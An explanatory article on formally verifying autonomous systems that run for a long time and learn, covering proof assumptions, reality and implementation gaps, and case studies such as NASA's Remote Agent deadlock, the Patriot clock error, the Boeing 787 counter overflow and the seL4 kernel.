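# Verifying autonomous systems that run for a long time and keep learning

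## What does it mean to verify an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions over time without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, pilotless aircraft, household robots and programs that trade shares. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes them as systems that decide for themselves what to do and when to do it. A robot arm on an assembly line usually falls outside the definition, however little help it needs. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), written for an IEEE working group, classes it as automated because its surroundings are so strictly controlled that its owners can predict all its behaviour.

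To verify a system is to check that it meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, and under which assumptions. Engineers call the separate task of checking that the specification describes what people need validation. Formal verification uses mathematical proof, and a computer usually checks every step. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, list operating-system kernels, cryptographic protocols and drone controllers among its successes. Each proof describes the system as it was when the proof was written, but an autonomous system may then run for months or years while its parts wear, its developers patch it and it learns from experience.

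### The form of every result

Whatever the tool, a verification result has one form: if these assumptions hold, every run of this model satisfies this specification. The formal model is a mathematical description of the system or its surroundings about which people can prove theorems, and a run is one possible history of that model. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the step from such a result to a real machine as a formula:

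(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". The model is m, x is whatever the designers used beforehand, such as training data or calibration logs, and Ĝ is the property they proved about m and x. The real system is w, e is the conditions it meets in operation, and G is the property people want it to have under those conditions. A stands for the assumptions, and u for m, x, w and e together. A theorem prover can settle the claim about m and x without any observation of the real system. It cannot settle A, which relates the model to a particular machine in a particular place. If A is false, the theorem is still true, but it doesn't show that the machine satisfies G.

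Researchers often leave their assumptions vague. Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance, and extracted 423 assumptions supporting 321 guarantees. The papers frequently underspecified assumptions about sensing and perception, and rarely stated assumptions about neural networks explicitly.

### A delivery robot that has to stop

Take a delivery robot in a corridor, moving at speed v towards an obstacle at distance d. Its brakes slow it at a constant rate b. It needs v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers v²/(2b) before it stands still. It stops in time if

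v²/(2b) ≤ d.

At 2 m/s, with brakes that give 2 m/s², it needs 1 m.

The specification is that the robot never goes past the obstacle. The model consists of the equations of motion plus a rule for the controller, which chooses at least every ε seconds whether to brake or to accelerate at up to A. Fulton and colleagues use the same problem as a teaching example, with a car and a stop sign. The proof must cover runs of any length, so it uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. Here the invariant is v² ≤ 2bd, which is the stopping condition rearranged.

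Braking preserves it. While the robot brakes, v² falls at the rate 2bv; d shrinks at the rate v, so 2bd falls at the rate 2bv as well, and the inequality survives. Accelerating could break it. The controller may therefore accelerate only when there is room for one whole interval of speeding up and a full stop afterwards, which works out as

2bd ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv).

With A at 1 m/s² and a new decision every tenth of a second, a robot moving at 2 m/s must have about 1.31 m in front of it before it may speed up. Under this rule, every step preserves the invariant, and since v² is never negative, d cannot become negative either. The argument doesn't depend on the length of the run, so it holds for ten years of operation as well as ten seconds, provided that the robot can still brake at rate b.

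*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves results of this kind for robots that steer in two dimensions among moving obstacles. Its models include sensor errors and imperfect actuators. It leaves bounds such as maximum speed and braking power as symbols, so one proof holds for every choice of their values.

### What a proof leaves unproved

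The trusted parts of a proof are everything it relies on without proving, including the specification, the verification tool, the operating system and the hardware. A verifier is sound if whatever it declares true is true, and users mostly take its soundness on trust. The standard example is seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) repeats the seL4 team's own caution that the theorem is only as good as the specification, and that it relies on unproved assumptions about how the compiler, the hardware and the boot code behave.

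Engineers also add assumptions along the way, sometimes to supply a mathematical fact that the tool cannot derive. According to *Using Proof Dependencies to Manage Verification Projects* (2026), such assumptions are a common cause of unsound results, and the remedy is a proof audit, in which people identify and review every assumption. For example, if an engineer assumes "d is always at least 1 m" to complete a proof, the result does not cover a person stepping out of a doorway less than 1 m away.

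Methods differ in how many runs they cover and in whether those runs are real:

- **Testing** runs the actual robot, or a simulation of it, a finite number of times. Five hundred clean stops are evidence about those five hundred stops. As Mitsch and colleagues put it, testing can reveal bugs but cannot show that there are none.
- **Model checking** explores every state that a finite model can reach. With speeds up to 2 m/s and distances up to 10 m, both in steps of 0.1, the corridor has at most 2,121 combinations, and a computer goes through them at once. The values in between drop out of the model.
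- **Theorem proving** covers infinitely many states by reasoning with symbols, as in the invariant above. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) describes this division of labour for TLA+, a widely used specification language that comes with a tool of each sort.
- **Runtime monitoring** uses a component that watches the running system and reports when a stated condition fails. It covers only the run in progress, but with the real brakes on the real floor. *Intent Formalization* (2026) notes the price: such checks slow the program down and catch an error only as it occurs.

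Detecting a problem also does not determine how to respond. In an example from Leahy and colleagues, a monitor can detect that a vehicle no longer slows as fast as it should, but it cannot choose whether the vehicle should brake earlier from then on, stop altogether, or drive only in less hazardous conditions.

### Three gaps

If the brakes wear until they give only 1 m/s², the robot needs 2 m to stop from 2 m/s. It still begins to brake 1 m from the obstacle, so it hits the obstacle at about 1.4 m/s. The proof is still valid, but it assumes brakes that give 2 m/s², which the robot no longer has.

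This mismatch between design-time models of the environment and the real world is the reality gap. For the software, the environment includes the robot's own brakes and wheels. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2020) uses the term and calls the operating environment arguably the biggest challenge outside the system itself. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls the mismatch the model gap. A cautious designer can narrow the gap by proving the robot safe for b = 1 from the start. The robot then keeps 2 m of clearance from the day it leaves the factory, and somebody still has to ensure that braking never falls below 1 m/s².

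Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue that no model of the real world can ever be precise, so one should verify a system's choices rather than their outcomes. Their method applies to agents whose program holds explicit beliefs and goals, and it checks that the agent never chooses an option it believes is unsafe. A robot that still believes its worn brakes are good would pass. The check is useful because it separates ignorance from a bad decision rule, but it doesn't protect people near the robot. The three state that their guarantees cover the system's decisions, not their overall effects.

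The requirement gap is the difference between what the specification says and what people need. A robot that never leaves its depot, or one that stops across a fire exit, meets a specification that only forbids collisions. Mitsch and colleagues faced this gap when verifying robots among moving obstacles, where no robot can rule out that something drives into it. A common definition, passive safety, requires only that the robot be standing still when a collision happens, so the robot may stop where an oncoming vehicle cannot avoid it. They therefore also proved a stricter property that leaves others room to manoeuvre and, separately, that a safe robot can still reach its goal. Krentsel and colleagues, who named the requirement gap, trace it to omission, ambiguity, conflict between requirements, and change in what people want. They doubt that anyone can certify it closed, because people often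 recognise unacceptable behaviour only when they see it.

The implementation gap is the difference between the model that somebody proved correct and the program that runs. Suppose the robot's program calculates in millimetres on a small processor with 16-bit integers, which cannot exceed 32,767. The square of 2,000 mm/s is 4,000,000, which typically wraps round to 2,304 on such a processor, so the program calculates a stopping distance of less than a millimetre. *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) presents a tool that looks for this kind of defect in small industrial controllers. It checks the same program twice, once against an abstract model and once at the device's word width, so if only the abstract check succeeds, the width must be the cause. The tool's soundness theorem guarantees that the device-level model includes every state the device can reach, as long as the description of the hardware is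 right, which has to be taken on trust.

Timing opens the same gap. The proof above requires a decision every tenth of a second. If a busy processor delays one decision by half a second, the robot covers 1 m before it starts to brake, which is all the room it had. *Beyond the Control Equations* (Chur, Johnsen and colleagues, 2026) examined 184 controllers in open-source robot software and found that many convert continuous theory to step-by-step code in an ad hoc way. None of the projects systematically checked that the theory's guarantees still held in the code. These were public repositories, not certified products, so the finding describes common practice more than safety-critical practice. *Model-based Testing of Practical Distributed Systems in Actor Model* (2025) describes the same problem in network protocols. Engineers verify the design in a specification language and then write the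 product in C++, Go or Java, where it has to cope with disks, memory and an operating system that the design left out. One partial remedy is to record what the code does and test whether the model allows it, a technique that *Specula* (2026) calls trace validation.

Other papers divide the problem slightly differently. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) counts four gaps between what stakeholders want and what happens in production, and argues that verification against a specification can close only the gap between specification and program. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (2026), on software that serves as a medical device, attributes the doubt that remains after a proof to properties nobody thought to state, untested assumptions about hardware and environment, and the argument that connects the model to the software. This is almost the same as the list above, but the paper is more hopeful,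 arguing that once an uncertainty has been named, a manufacturer can record it in the safety file and watch for it in service.

### What changes while the system runs

An invariant proved for a model holds however long the model runs, but the gaps between the model and the real system can widen over time as the system's surroundings, its software and what it has learned change.

A system's surroundings change through wear, weather and new furniture in the corridor. Sometimes the system itself causes the change, as when people get used to a robot and start to cut in front of it. Krentsel and colleagues write that models age, and recommend that developers state their important assumptions, monitor them and track versions.

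An update is any replacement of part of a deployed system, whether by its developers or by its own learning. An update can affect a verified program without changing the program itself. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a program that runs correctly on a graphics processor until a new driver leaves it with less memory, and it crashes. How much safety evidence an update invalidates depends on the kind of evidence. Fulton and colleagues point out that if the evidence is purely statistical, such as a number of miles without an accident, even a slight modification means starting again. A proof can remain valid after some updates. Mitsch and colleagues deliberately left some of the robot's choices open in their model so that the proof covers a family of controllers, and a faster algorithm or a better sensor does not necessarily require a new proof.

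Learning after deployment is any change in a system's behaviour that comes from data or experience it gathers in use: new weights (the numbers that determine what a neural network computes), stored memories, learned maps or rewritten code. Suppose the robot estimates its own braking rate from past stops. After a dry summer it settles on 2.5 m/s² and allows itself to come within 0.8 m at full speed. On a floor where the true rate is 2 m/s², it needs 1 m to stop. The same mechanism could have saved the robot with worn brakes by detecting that b had dropped to 1. Learning can therefore narrow the reality gap, but it also changes the program that was verified. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) concludes that verification at design time alone is likely to be insufficient, because the knowledge it assumes changes at run time. Leahy and colleagues would like the system to work out how far such changes have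 weakened its original verification, and perhaps to redo part of it. They add that someone would then have to verify the part of the system that does the redoing.

Specialists still consider much of this unresolved. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (June 2026), which came out of a workshop held two years earlier, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues list among the unsolved problems how to model open environments realistically while still allowing proofs, and how to turn results about a single neural network into a guarantee for the whole system. They also know of no settled way to combine proofs, simulations, tests and physical experiments into one convincing safety case, and they want that case kept under review for as long as the system is in service.

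## Why do systems that passed their checks fail in service?

A system can pass careful checks and still fail because of something the checks did not cover. Programmers may add code after the check, the fault may lie in unverified code around a verified core, or the system may run longer than its designers planned. Investigators have documented failures from each of these causes in enough detail to trace them step by step.

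### Remote Agent: a deadlock in new code

Remote Agent was a NASA program that controlled the spacecraft Deep Space 1 for parts of one week in May 1999. It received goals, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours, and worked out the commands on board. Ground controllers usually send a spacecraft a detailed sequence of timed commands instead. One component of Remote Agent made plans, another diagnosed faults, and a third, the Executive, carried out the plans by running many tasks at the same time.

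*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how a NASA group model-checked part of the Executive in April and May 1997. The group used SPIN, a model checker that explores every order in which concurrent tasks can take their turns. SPIN cannot read LISP, the Executive's programming language, so the group rewrote about 3,000 lines of LISP by hand as a 500-line model. The modelling took about 12 person-weeks and the checking about one week. A typical search covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states and took at most 20 seconds.

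The model covered the Executive's locks. If a task needs the camera to stay on, it locks that condition so that no other task can switch the camera off. A background task called the daemon compares the locks with a record of the spacecraft's state and intervenes if a locked condition stops holding. The group checked that every task releases its locks before it ends and that, whenever a locked condition fails, every task relying on it eventually stops. They found five errors: one broke the rule about releasing locks, three broke the rule about stopping tasks, and one only made the program do some work twice. The developers agreed that testing would probably have missed them. The group had simplified the program without proving that the simplifications preserved every error, so finding no errors would have been weak evidence that the LISP code was correct. But all five errors were also in the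 LISP code.

One of the five was in the daemon, which sleeps until a lock or the spacecraft's state changes. A change might arrive while the daemon is busy, so each change also adds one to a counter. Before sleeping, the daemon compares the counter with the value it stored earlier, and sleeps only if the two are equal. SPIN found an order of events in which a change arrives after the comparison but before the sleep, so the daemon sleeps through it. The group recommended putting the comparison and the sleep inside a critical section, a stretch of code that the scheduler may not interrupt.

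Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, 17 May 1999. By about 7 a.m. on Tuesday it had failed to switch off the ion engine as planned, according to *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues. The spacecraft was healthy, but two of the Executive's tasks were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The controllers used the Executive's low-level commands to collect information and then stopped the experiment. By late afternoon the team had found the cause, a missing critical section.

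Call the two tasks A and B. Each waits for the other's signal, does some work, and then signals back. The deadlock arises like this:

1. A compares the counter of B's signals with the value it stored on its previous pass. The two are equal, so A's next instruction is to sleep until B signals.
2. Before A reaches that instruction, the scheduler switches to B.
3. B sends its signal. The counter goes up by one, and the signal wakes every task that is asleep waiting for it. A is not asleep yet, so the signal has no effect on A.
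4. B finishes its pass and goes to sleep until A signals.
5. The scheduler switches back to A, which has already made its comparison and goes to sleep. B has already sent the signal that A is waiting for, and will not send another until A wakes it.

The deadlock needs the switch to fall in the short interval after A checks the counter and before it goes to sleep. If B had signalled earlier, A would have found a changed counter and stayed awake, and if B had signalled later, the signal would have woken A.

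Testing missed the race because the deadlock depended on the scheduler's timing, which testers do not control and which varies with the operating system and the other tasks running. Havelund and colleagues report more than 300 hours of system-level testing on the flight testbed, and Nayak and colleagues report that the race had occurred thousands of times on the ground without causing a deadlock. Those results were therefore evidence about ground timing. How much any number of failure-free hours can prove is a separate statistical question.

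The group had found the same error in the daemon two years earlier. It appeared again because a programmer wrote the faulty code after the first verification. Havelund and colleagues add that the 1997 work was meant to evaluate model checking. The group had neither the assignment nor the staff to verify the whole Executive. Their results held for the code they had modelled, and nobody repeated the check on code written later.

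A second safeguard may have failed in the same way. Ron Garret, who designed the special language for programming the Executive, told Bell in *LISP in Space* that the team also had a proof that programs in this language could not deadlock. The proof assumed that programmers would use only the language's own constructs. One programmer could not get the behaviour he needed that way, so he called a lower-level LISP function instead. Garret blames himself for not telling him that the guarantee depended on this assumption. Garret's memory of that week is not fully reliable. He recalls reviving the stuck session by sending the missing signal, but the team's written reports say that they ended the session and flew a new scenario on Friday. His account of the loophole, however, fits the code that Havelund and colleagues analysed.

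The NASA group heard about the failure and offered to help. On Friday they received the Executive's source code, without being told where the error was, and gave themselves until Monday to find it. Some of them read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, which they passed to the others on Saturday without saying what they suspected. The others wrote an abstract version in Java and ran Java PathFinder, a tool the group had built after 1997 to translate Java into SPIN's input language. On Sunday morning the tool found the deadlock that had occurred in flight.

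The group already knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the Executive, and people on both sides of the experiment recognised the pattern from 1997. The weekend is good evidence that a model checker can confirm a suspicion quickly, but weaker evidence that the group would have found the error in the whole Executive without a hint.

By then the spacecraft had already flown again with the error still in place. The Remote Agent team had written a patch on Tuesday and tested it overnight together with a new six-hour scenario. The project's managers accepted the scenario but refused the patch, because they thought it hadn't been tested enough and because the deadlock was very unlikely to recur within six hours. The team prepared a procedure in case it did. The scenario ran on Friday morning without a deadlock, and Remote Agent met the rest of its objectives.

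The managers were following a practice established months earlier. From January 1999 a board had to approve every change to the software, and it rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. Each fix altered a system that had already been through several rounds of testing, and repeating those rounds was becoming impossible. On one of the most realistic testbeds, the team could run only ten tests in four weeks. Leaving a known, rare fault in place was safer than changing the software for a six-hour run, but it would not have been for a mission lasting years, because the same race condition would recur many times and give the fault more chances to occur.

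The planner's tests had also wrongly assumed that the spacecraft would never take more than 20 minutes to turn, when real turns could take over an hour. This was one reason new planner problems came to light on the ground in early 1999, and the team designed new planner tests before the flight. During Friday's run, a message about the state of the ion engine was lost on its way to Remote Agent. Remote Agent's record of the engine was then wrong, though this happened to be harmless. According to *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), the team knew about this weakness and had left it out of the experiment's scope.

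### Three verified systems and sixteen bugs

Lost messages also caused trouble in software with machine-checked proofs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each, several servers keep copies of the same data so that the service survives when one server crashes. The developers had proved that the protocol the servers follow to keep the copies consistent meets its specification. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs by reading the code, injecting network and disk faults, and checking whether bugs from one system also occurred in the others.

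| Where the bug lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool accepted any program when the prover crashed |
| Interface code | 11 | Chapar lost updates for good when the network dropped a packet |

The interface code connects the proved part to the operating system, the disk and the network. It is typically only a few hundred lines long, but nine of its 11 bugs made servers crash or hang. Five concerned communication. Chapar's proof, for example, assumed a reliable network, but its interface code sent updates by UDP, which can lose or repeat packets. If a packet was lost, clients of the receiving server never saw that update, and later updates that depended on it could be blocked too. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code of the three, had no bugs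 of this kind.

The bug in IronFleet's build tool, NuBuild, disabled the check itself. NuBuild passes each source file to a verifier called Dafny, which starts a theorem prover called Z3. NuBuild then reads Dafny's output and continues if it finds no errors. When Z3 crashes, Dafny prints its usual summary with an error count, then a message that the prover has died. The count includes only errors that Z3 found, so it is zero after a crash. NuBuild stopped reading after the summary and missed the message. It then declared the program verified and compiled it, even if the program contained a plainly false statement.

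Fonseca and colleagues found that IronFleet's build tool, NuBuild, approved files when the Z3 prover crashed. They noticed because the IronFleet package contained a 64-bit version of Z3 with 32-bit libraries, so the prover could not start. A crash could also be less visible, for example if a machine ran short of memory and the operating system killed the prover. NuBuild can spread the work over many machines, so one faulty machine could have approved a few files at random without checking them while the rest worked properly. The fix was to check for the crash message first.

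Other bugs appeared only after a system had been running for a while. A Verdi server that has been offline fetches the requests it missed from the leading server. After about 200 missed requests, the leader's reply was too big for the memory set aside for it and crashed the returning server. Once the developers had enlarged that memory, the reply exceeded the maximum packet size after about 2,500 missed requests, and the leader stopped answering its clients. With both problems patched, Fonseca and colleagues found that when a server had missed more than 500,000 requests, the leader ran out of stack memory while building the list of them and crashed. This third crash happened in a function that the tools had generated from verified code. The proof covered the list the function returns but not the memory it uses. A short test, with a server offline only briefly, would have revealed none of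 the three bugs.

The IronFleet specification is an example of the requirement gap. Users of such a system generally expect it to carry out each request exactly once, even if the network delivers the request twice. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include the property. They added a comment saying so. Anyone who relied on the proof without reading the specification closely could still have wrongly assumed that it covered this property.

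Fonseca and colleagues also spent more than eight months looking for errors in the proved protocols and found none, although such protocols are notoriously hard to implement. They counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four unverified systems (LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra), with at least one in each. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. They say the difference arises because a verified part can violate its proved properties only if the code contains an error and the specification or tools contain another that happens to hide it.

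MIT's lecture notes on the paper, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, are slightly more cautious, allowing that the proved parts may contain undiscovered bugs. The notes also mention similar interface bugs in FSCQ, a verified file system, so the pattern is not peculiar to these three prototypes. Still, three systems and 16 bugs are a small sample for estimating how common each type is.

### The Patriot clock and the Boeing 787 counter

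On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot missile battery guarding the nearby air base did not fire. The US General Accounting Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time (*Patriot Missile Defense*, 1992).

Once the radar has detected a missile, the computer predicts where the missile will be next and examines only that region of the sky. For this it needs the missile's speed and the time. The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so the computer had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, just as 1/3 does in decimal. The computer's registers held 24 bits, and with 23 digits after the point the stored value comes out as

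0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰).

Every time in seconds was therefore too small by a factor of 2⁻²⁰, or about one part in a million. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3,600,000 tenths, which is 360,000 seconds, and the error was

360,000 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.3433 seconds.

GAO calculated how far this moved the region that the radar examined:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift (metres) |
|---|---|---|
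| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The shifts correspond to a missile moving at about 2,000 m/s. At the Scud speed GAO gives elsewhere, 3,750 miles per hour, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 m. Either shift is far more than the system could tolerate. According to the Patriot's project office, the system could no longer track a Scud once the region it searched for the missile had shifted by half its size, which took about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

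The rounding error had done little harm for years, until an incomplete software update made it dangerous. To predict a missile's position, the computer needs the time between two radar detections, not the time since it was switched on. If both readings are too small by one part in a million, so is the difference between them, which is an error of only a microsecond for detections a second apart. According to Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, programmers modified the old software during the Gulf conflict to cope with fast ballistic missiles, and added a more accurate routine for converting clock time. The program needed this routine in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The computer then subtracted a time converted by the old routine from one converted by the new routine, so the errors no longer cancelled. After 100 hours of running,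 it calculated an interval of 1 second as about 1.34 seconds.

Nobody had expected a Patriot battery to run for 100 hours. The system was designed to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles, and it was supposed to move often and operate for only a few hours at each site to avoid detection. In the Gulf, the Army put the batteries in fixed positions and left them on. Army officials told GAO they had assumed users were not running their systems for 8 or more hours at a time.

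On 11 February 1991, two weeks before the missile attack on Dhahran, the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the region where the radar looked for a target shifted by 20 per cent after 8 hours of running. The data came from recorders that Israeli commanders had attached to their Patriots. American commanders had declined to attach them for fear that they might shut the system down. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so half the region would be lost after 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours, but the office did not do this calculation. It released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could cause a shift, without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and would have removed the shift by setting the clock back to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after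 the attack.

The clock error explains why the battery did not engage the Scud, but a battery with a correct clock might still have failed to stop it. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

Unlike clock errors of this kind, which grow gradually, a counter can overflow without warning. In a 2015 directive in the Federal Register, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation in the United States, reported that a Boeing 787 could lose all its alternating-current power after 248 days of continuous power. A software counter in each generator control unit overflows at that point, and the unit switches to a failsafe mode. This is the same kind of defect as the overflow in the delivery robot's 16-bit stopping calculation. The directive gives neither the counter's size nor its unit, but a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second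 would overflow after 2³¹ hundredths, or 248.55 days, which is consistent with the reported figure.

Aircraft carry several generators so that they can tolerate the failure of one. That does not help here, because the four main control units run the same software, and units powered up together all reach day 248 together. The plane would then lose its power, even in flight, and the FAA warned that it could go out of control. Boeing found the problem in laboratory testing, and the directive does not mention any failure in flight.

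### Which checks to repeat, and when

The Remote Agent case suggests repeating model checking whenever somebody adds or changes concurrent code. The main obstacle is the time this takes. Modeling a large program from scratch can take weeks, whereas the group needed only about two hours to abstract the small fragment they examined over the weekend. It takes less work to search the rest of the program, and any new code, for error patterns that a check has already found. Havelund and colleagues later automated the translation from program to model so that developers could check their code as they wrote it. A project also needs to set aside time for rechecking repairs, or it will end up like Deep Space 1, with a patch that its managers consider too risky to install.

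For verified software, Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing the verification tools themselves, at the latest when a team builds the version it will deploy, by giving them a program that ought to fail and confirming that it does. They test specifications by disabling parts of the code at random and checking whether the proof still succeeds. If it does, the specification probably omits something. This test is worth repeating whenever the specification changes. The interface code needs tests with lost packets, interrupted disk writes and failing system calls. These are worth rerunning when the operating system, a library or the network changes, because each change can break an assumption even if the proved code stays the same. Their toolkit of such tests detects 13 of the 16 bugs in their study.

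The Patriot's checks became out of date when the Army changed how it used the system, and again when programmers changed the software. Longer runs, faster targets and fixed positions were each a reason to recalculate the timing error, and the new conversion routine was a reason to check every place where the program converted time. After the war, the project office ran an endurance test to see whether long runs caused other problems. Such a test has to last longer than the longest intended run, or else operators need a limit on running time, stated in hours.

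Before a system enters service, engineers can use a counter's size and counting speed to calculate when it will overflow. The FAA ordered airlines to switch off the 787's electrical power at least every 120 days, less than half the time to overflow. This takes about one hour of work. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) then required airlines to install new software in all six generator control units within 12 months. Airlines could stop the regular power-downs once they had installed it.

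Restarting works for a clock or a counter because it returns the system to a state that engineers have tested. It does not fix errors in data that the system keeps through a restart. If the delivery robot saves its estimate of its braking performance to disk, restarting it every 120 days does not correct a wrong estimate, so somebody has to check the estimate itself.

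## How can a proof about a design be tied to the code that runs?

Code written after the model check introduced Remote Agent's deadlock, because nothing connected the hand-written model to the program as it changed. Engineers can make this connection in four main ways. They can prove that the code follows the design, run a monitor derived from the proved model, check the proof's assumptions about the environment while the system runs, or compare recordings of the running system with its specification.

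### Proving that the code refines the design

A program refines a specification if the specification allows everything the program can do. Suppose the delivery robot's specification allows it to brake at any time and, at 2 m/s, to accelerate only when the obstacle is at least 1.31 m ahead. A program that accelerates at that speed only when the obstacle is at least 2 m ahead refines this specification, because it does nothing the specification forbids. If no behavior the specification allows takes the robot past the obstacle, no run of the program does either.

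To prove refinement, engineers first define which states of the program correspond to which states of the specification. For example, the value 1,310 in the program's distance variable might correspond to 1.31 m. They then prove that whenever the two are in corresponding states and the program takes a step, the specification allows a step after which their states correspond again. The correspondence therefore continues to hold after any number of steps.

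The best-known case is seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof. It offers only basic services, such as running tasks, passing messages between them and controlling which memory each task can use. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Klein and colleagues (2009) linked an abstract specification of what each operation does, a more detailed executable specification, and the C program. They proved that the C program refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract one, so the C program also refines the abstract specification. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop, no matter what the programs running on it do, even if they are malicious.

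The 2009 proof took the C compiler on trust. For some processors, an automatic tool now proves that the compiled machine code behaves as the C program does, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains:

| Assumption | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 hand-written lines (on ARM processors) are correct |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines bring the kernel into a correct starting state |
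| Hardware | The processor works as modelled, within its operating conditions |
| Caches and address translation | The kernel manages them correctly, and they do not alter its results |
| Virtual memory | The team found, by hand, every condition that makes the kernel's own memory accesses behave as the proof expects |
| Devices that write straight to memory | They are absent or do not misbehave |
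| Hidden channels (confidentiality proof only) | Secrets can leak only through channels in the model, which leaves out timing |

A robot builder can easily break the assumption about devices. Many cameras and network cards write directly into memory, and a faulty driver could make one of them overwrite the kernel. Someone then has to verify the driver too, or use hardware that restricts which memory the device can reach.

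Klein and colleagues report that designing and coding the kernel took 2.2 person-years and the proof took about 20, of which 9 went into general tools and 11 into seL4 itself. They expected a second kernel of this kind to need 6 person-years. Student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before its verification began, and the proof uncovered another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, and some of these could crash the kernel or open a security hole.

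For a system that changes in service, the cost of repairing the proof matters more than the cost of the first one. Klein and colleagues recorded it for several changes:

| Change | Size | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisations | Small | Little, roughly in proportion to the change |
| A system call that combines existing ones | One day to design and write | Under 1 person-week |
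| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months to design and write | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions to answer a message | Under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

The last change took a lot of work because it broke invariants that the rest of the kernel relied on, and the team had to prove the altered invariants again for every operation. The number of lines in a patch is therefore a poor guide to how much work it takes to verify it again. Fixing implementation errors, a common kind of change, was no longer needed in verified code.

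Moving the kernel to a new processor also takes new proofs. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the seL4 proofs, announced proofs for 64-bit ARM processors of functional correctness in April 2024, protection against unauthorised changes to data in April 2025, and protection against unauthorised reading in August 2026. The kernel had already been verified on other processors when this work began.

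The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since the proof was finished in 2009. It also reports that people have since found defects in unverified versions of the kernel, such as the multicore one, and small defects in every class of unverified code that the verified versions depend on. This is the project's account of its own product, but independent tests of CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, had a similar result. Researchers spent six processor-years testing it with random programs and found no case in which the version then under development produced wrong code. They found such cases in every other compiler they tested. Similarly, Fonseca and colleagues found that the bugs in the three distributed systems they studied were outside the proved protocols.

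### A helicopter with one compromised component

DARPA, the US military's research agency, used seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). One of the programme's vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that had flown autonomously for years. In 2013 a team of professional hackers working for DARPA took control of the original version and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

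*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the flight that followed the redesign. In February 2017, the helicopter took off in Mesa, Arizona, and flew its course while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the safety pilot never had to touch the controls. DARPA says two test pilots were on board.

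Boeing's engineers had moved the mission computer's software onto seL4 in stages. They first ran all the software, unchanged, inside one virtual machine, which by itself adds no security. Then they split it into several virtual machines, and finally they rewrote mission management, communication and encryption as small separate components. The camera software stayed in a virtual machine running ordinary Linux, which the designers expected to have vulnerabilities. For the test, the attackers had all the code and documentation and full administrator rights inside that machine. They could not get out of it because seL4 gave it access only to a channel to the mission manager. The worst they could do was send false data through that channel, and the mission manager checks what it receives.

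This approach takes less work than verifying everything, because the verified kernel limits the damage that unverified code can do. But it works only for properties that the division into components can enforce. The argument from the kernel's theorems to the claim that only authorised commands reach the flight computer was still informal, and it assumed that the encryption component was correct. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* says the method is less useful if the components or their connections change at run time. Isolation also does not make a component's output correct. If the delivery robot keeps its learned braking estimate in a protected component, an attacker cannot alter the estimate, but it may still be wrong.

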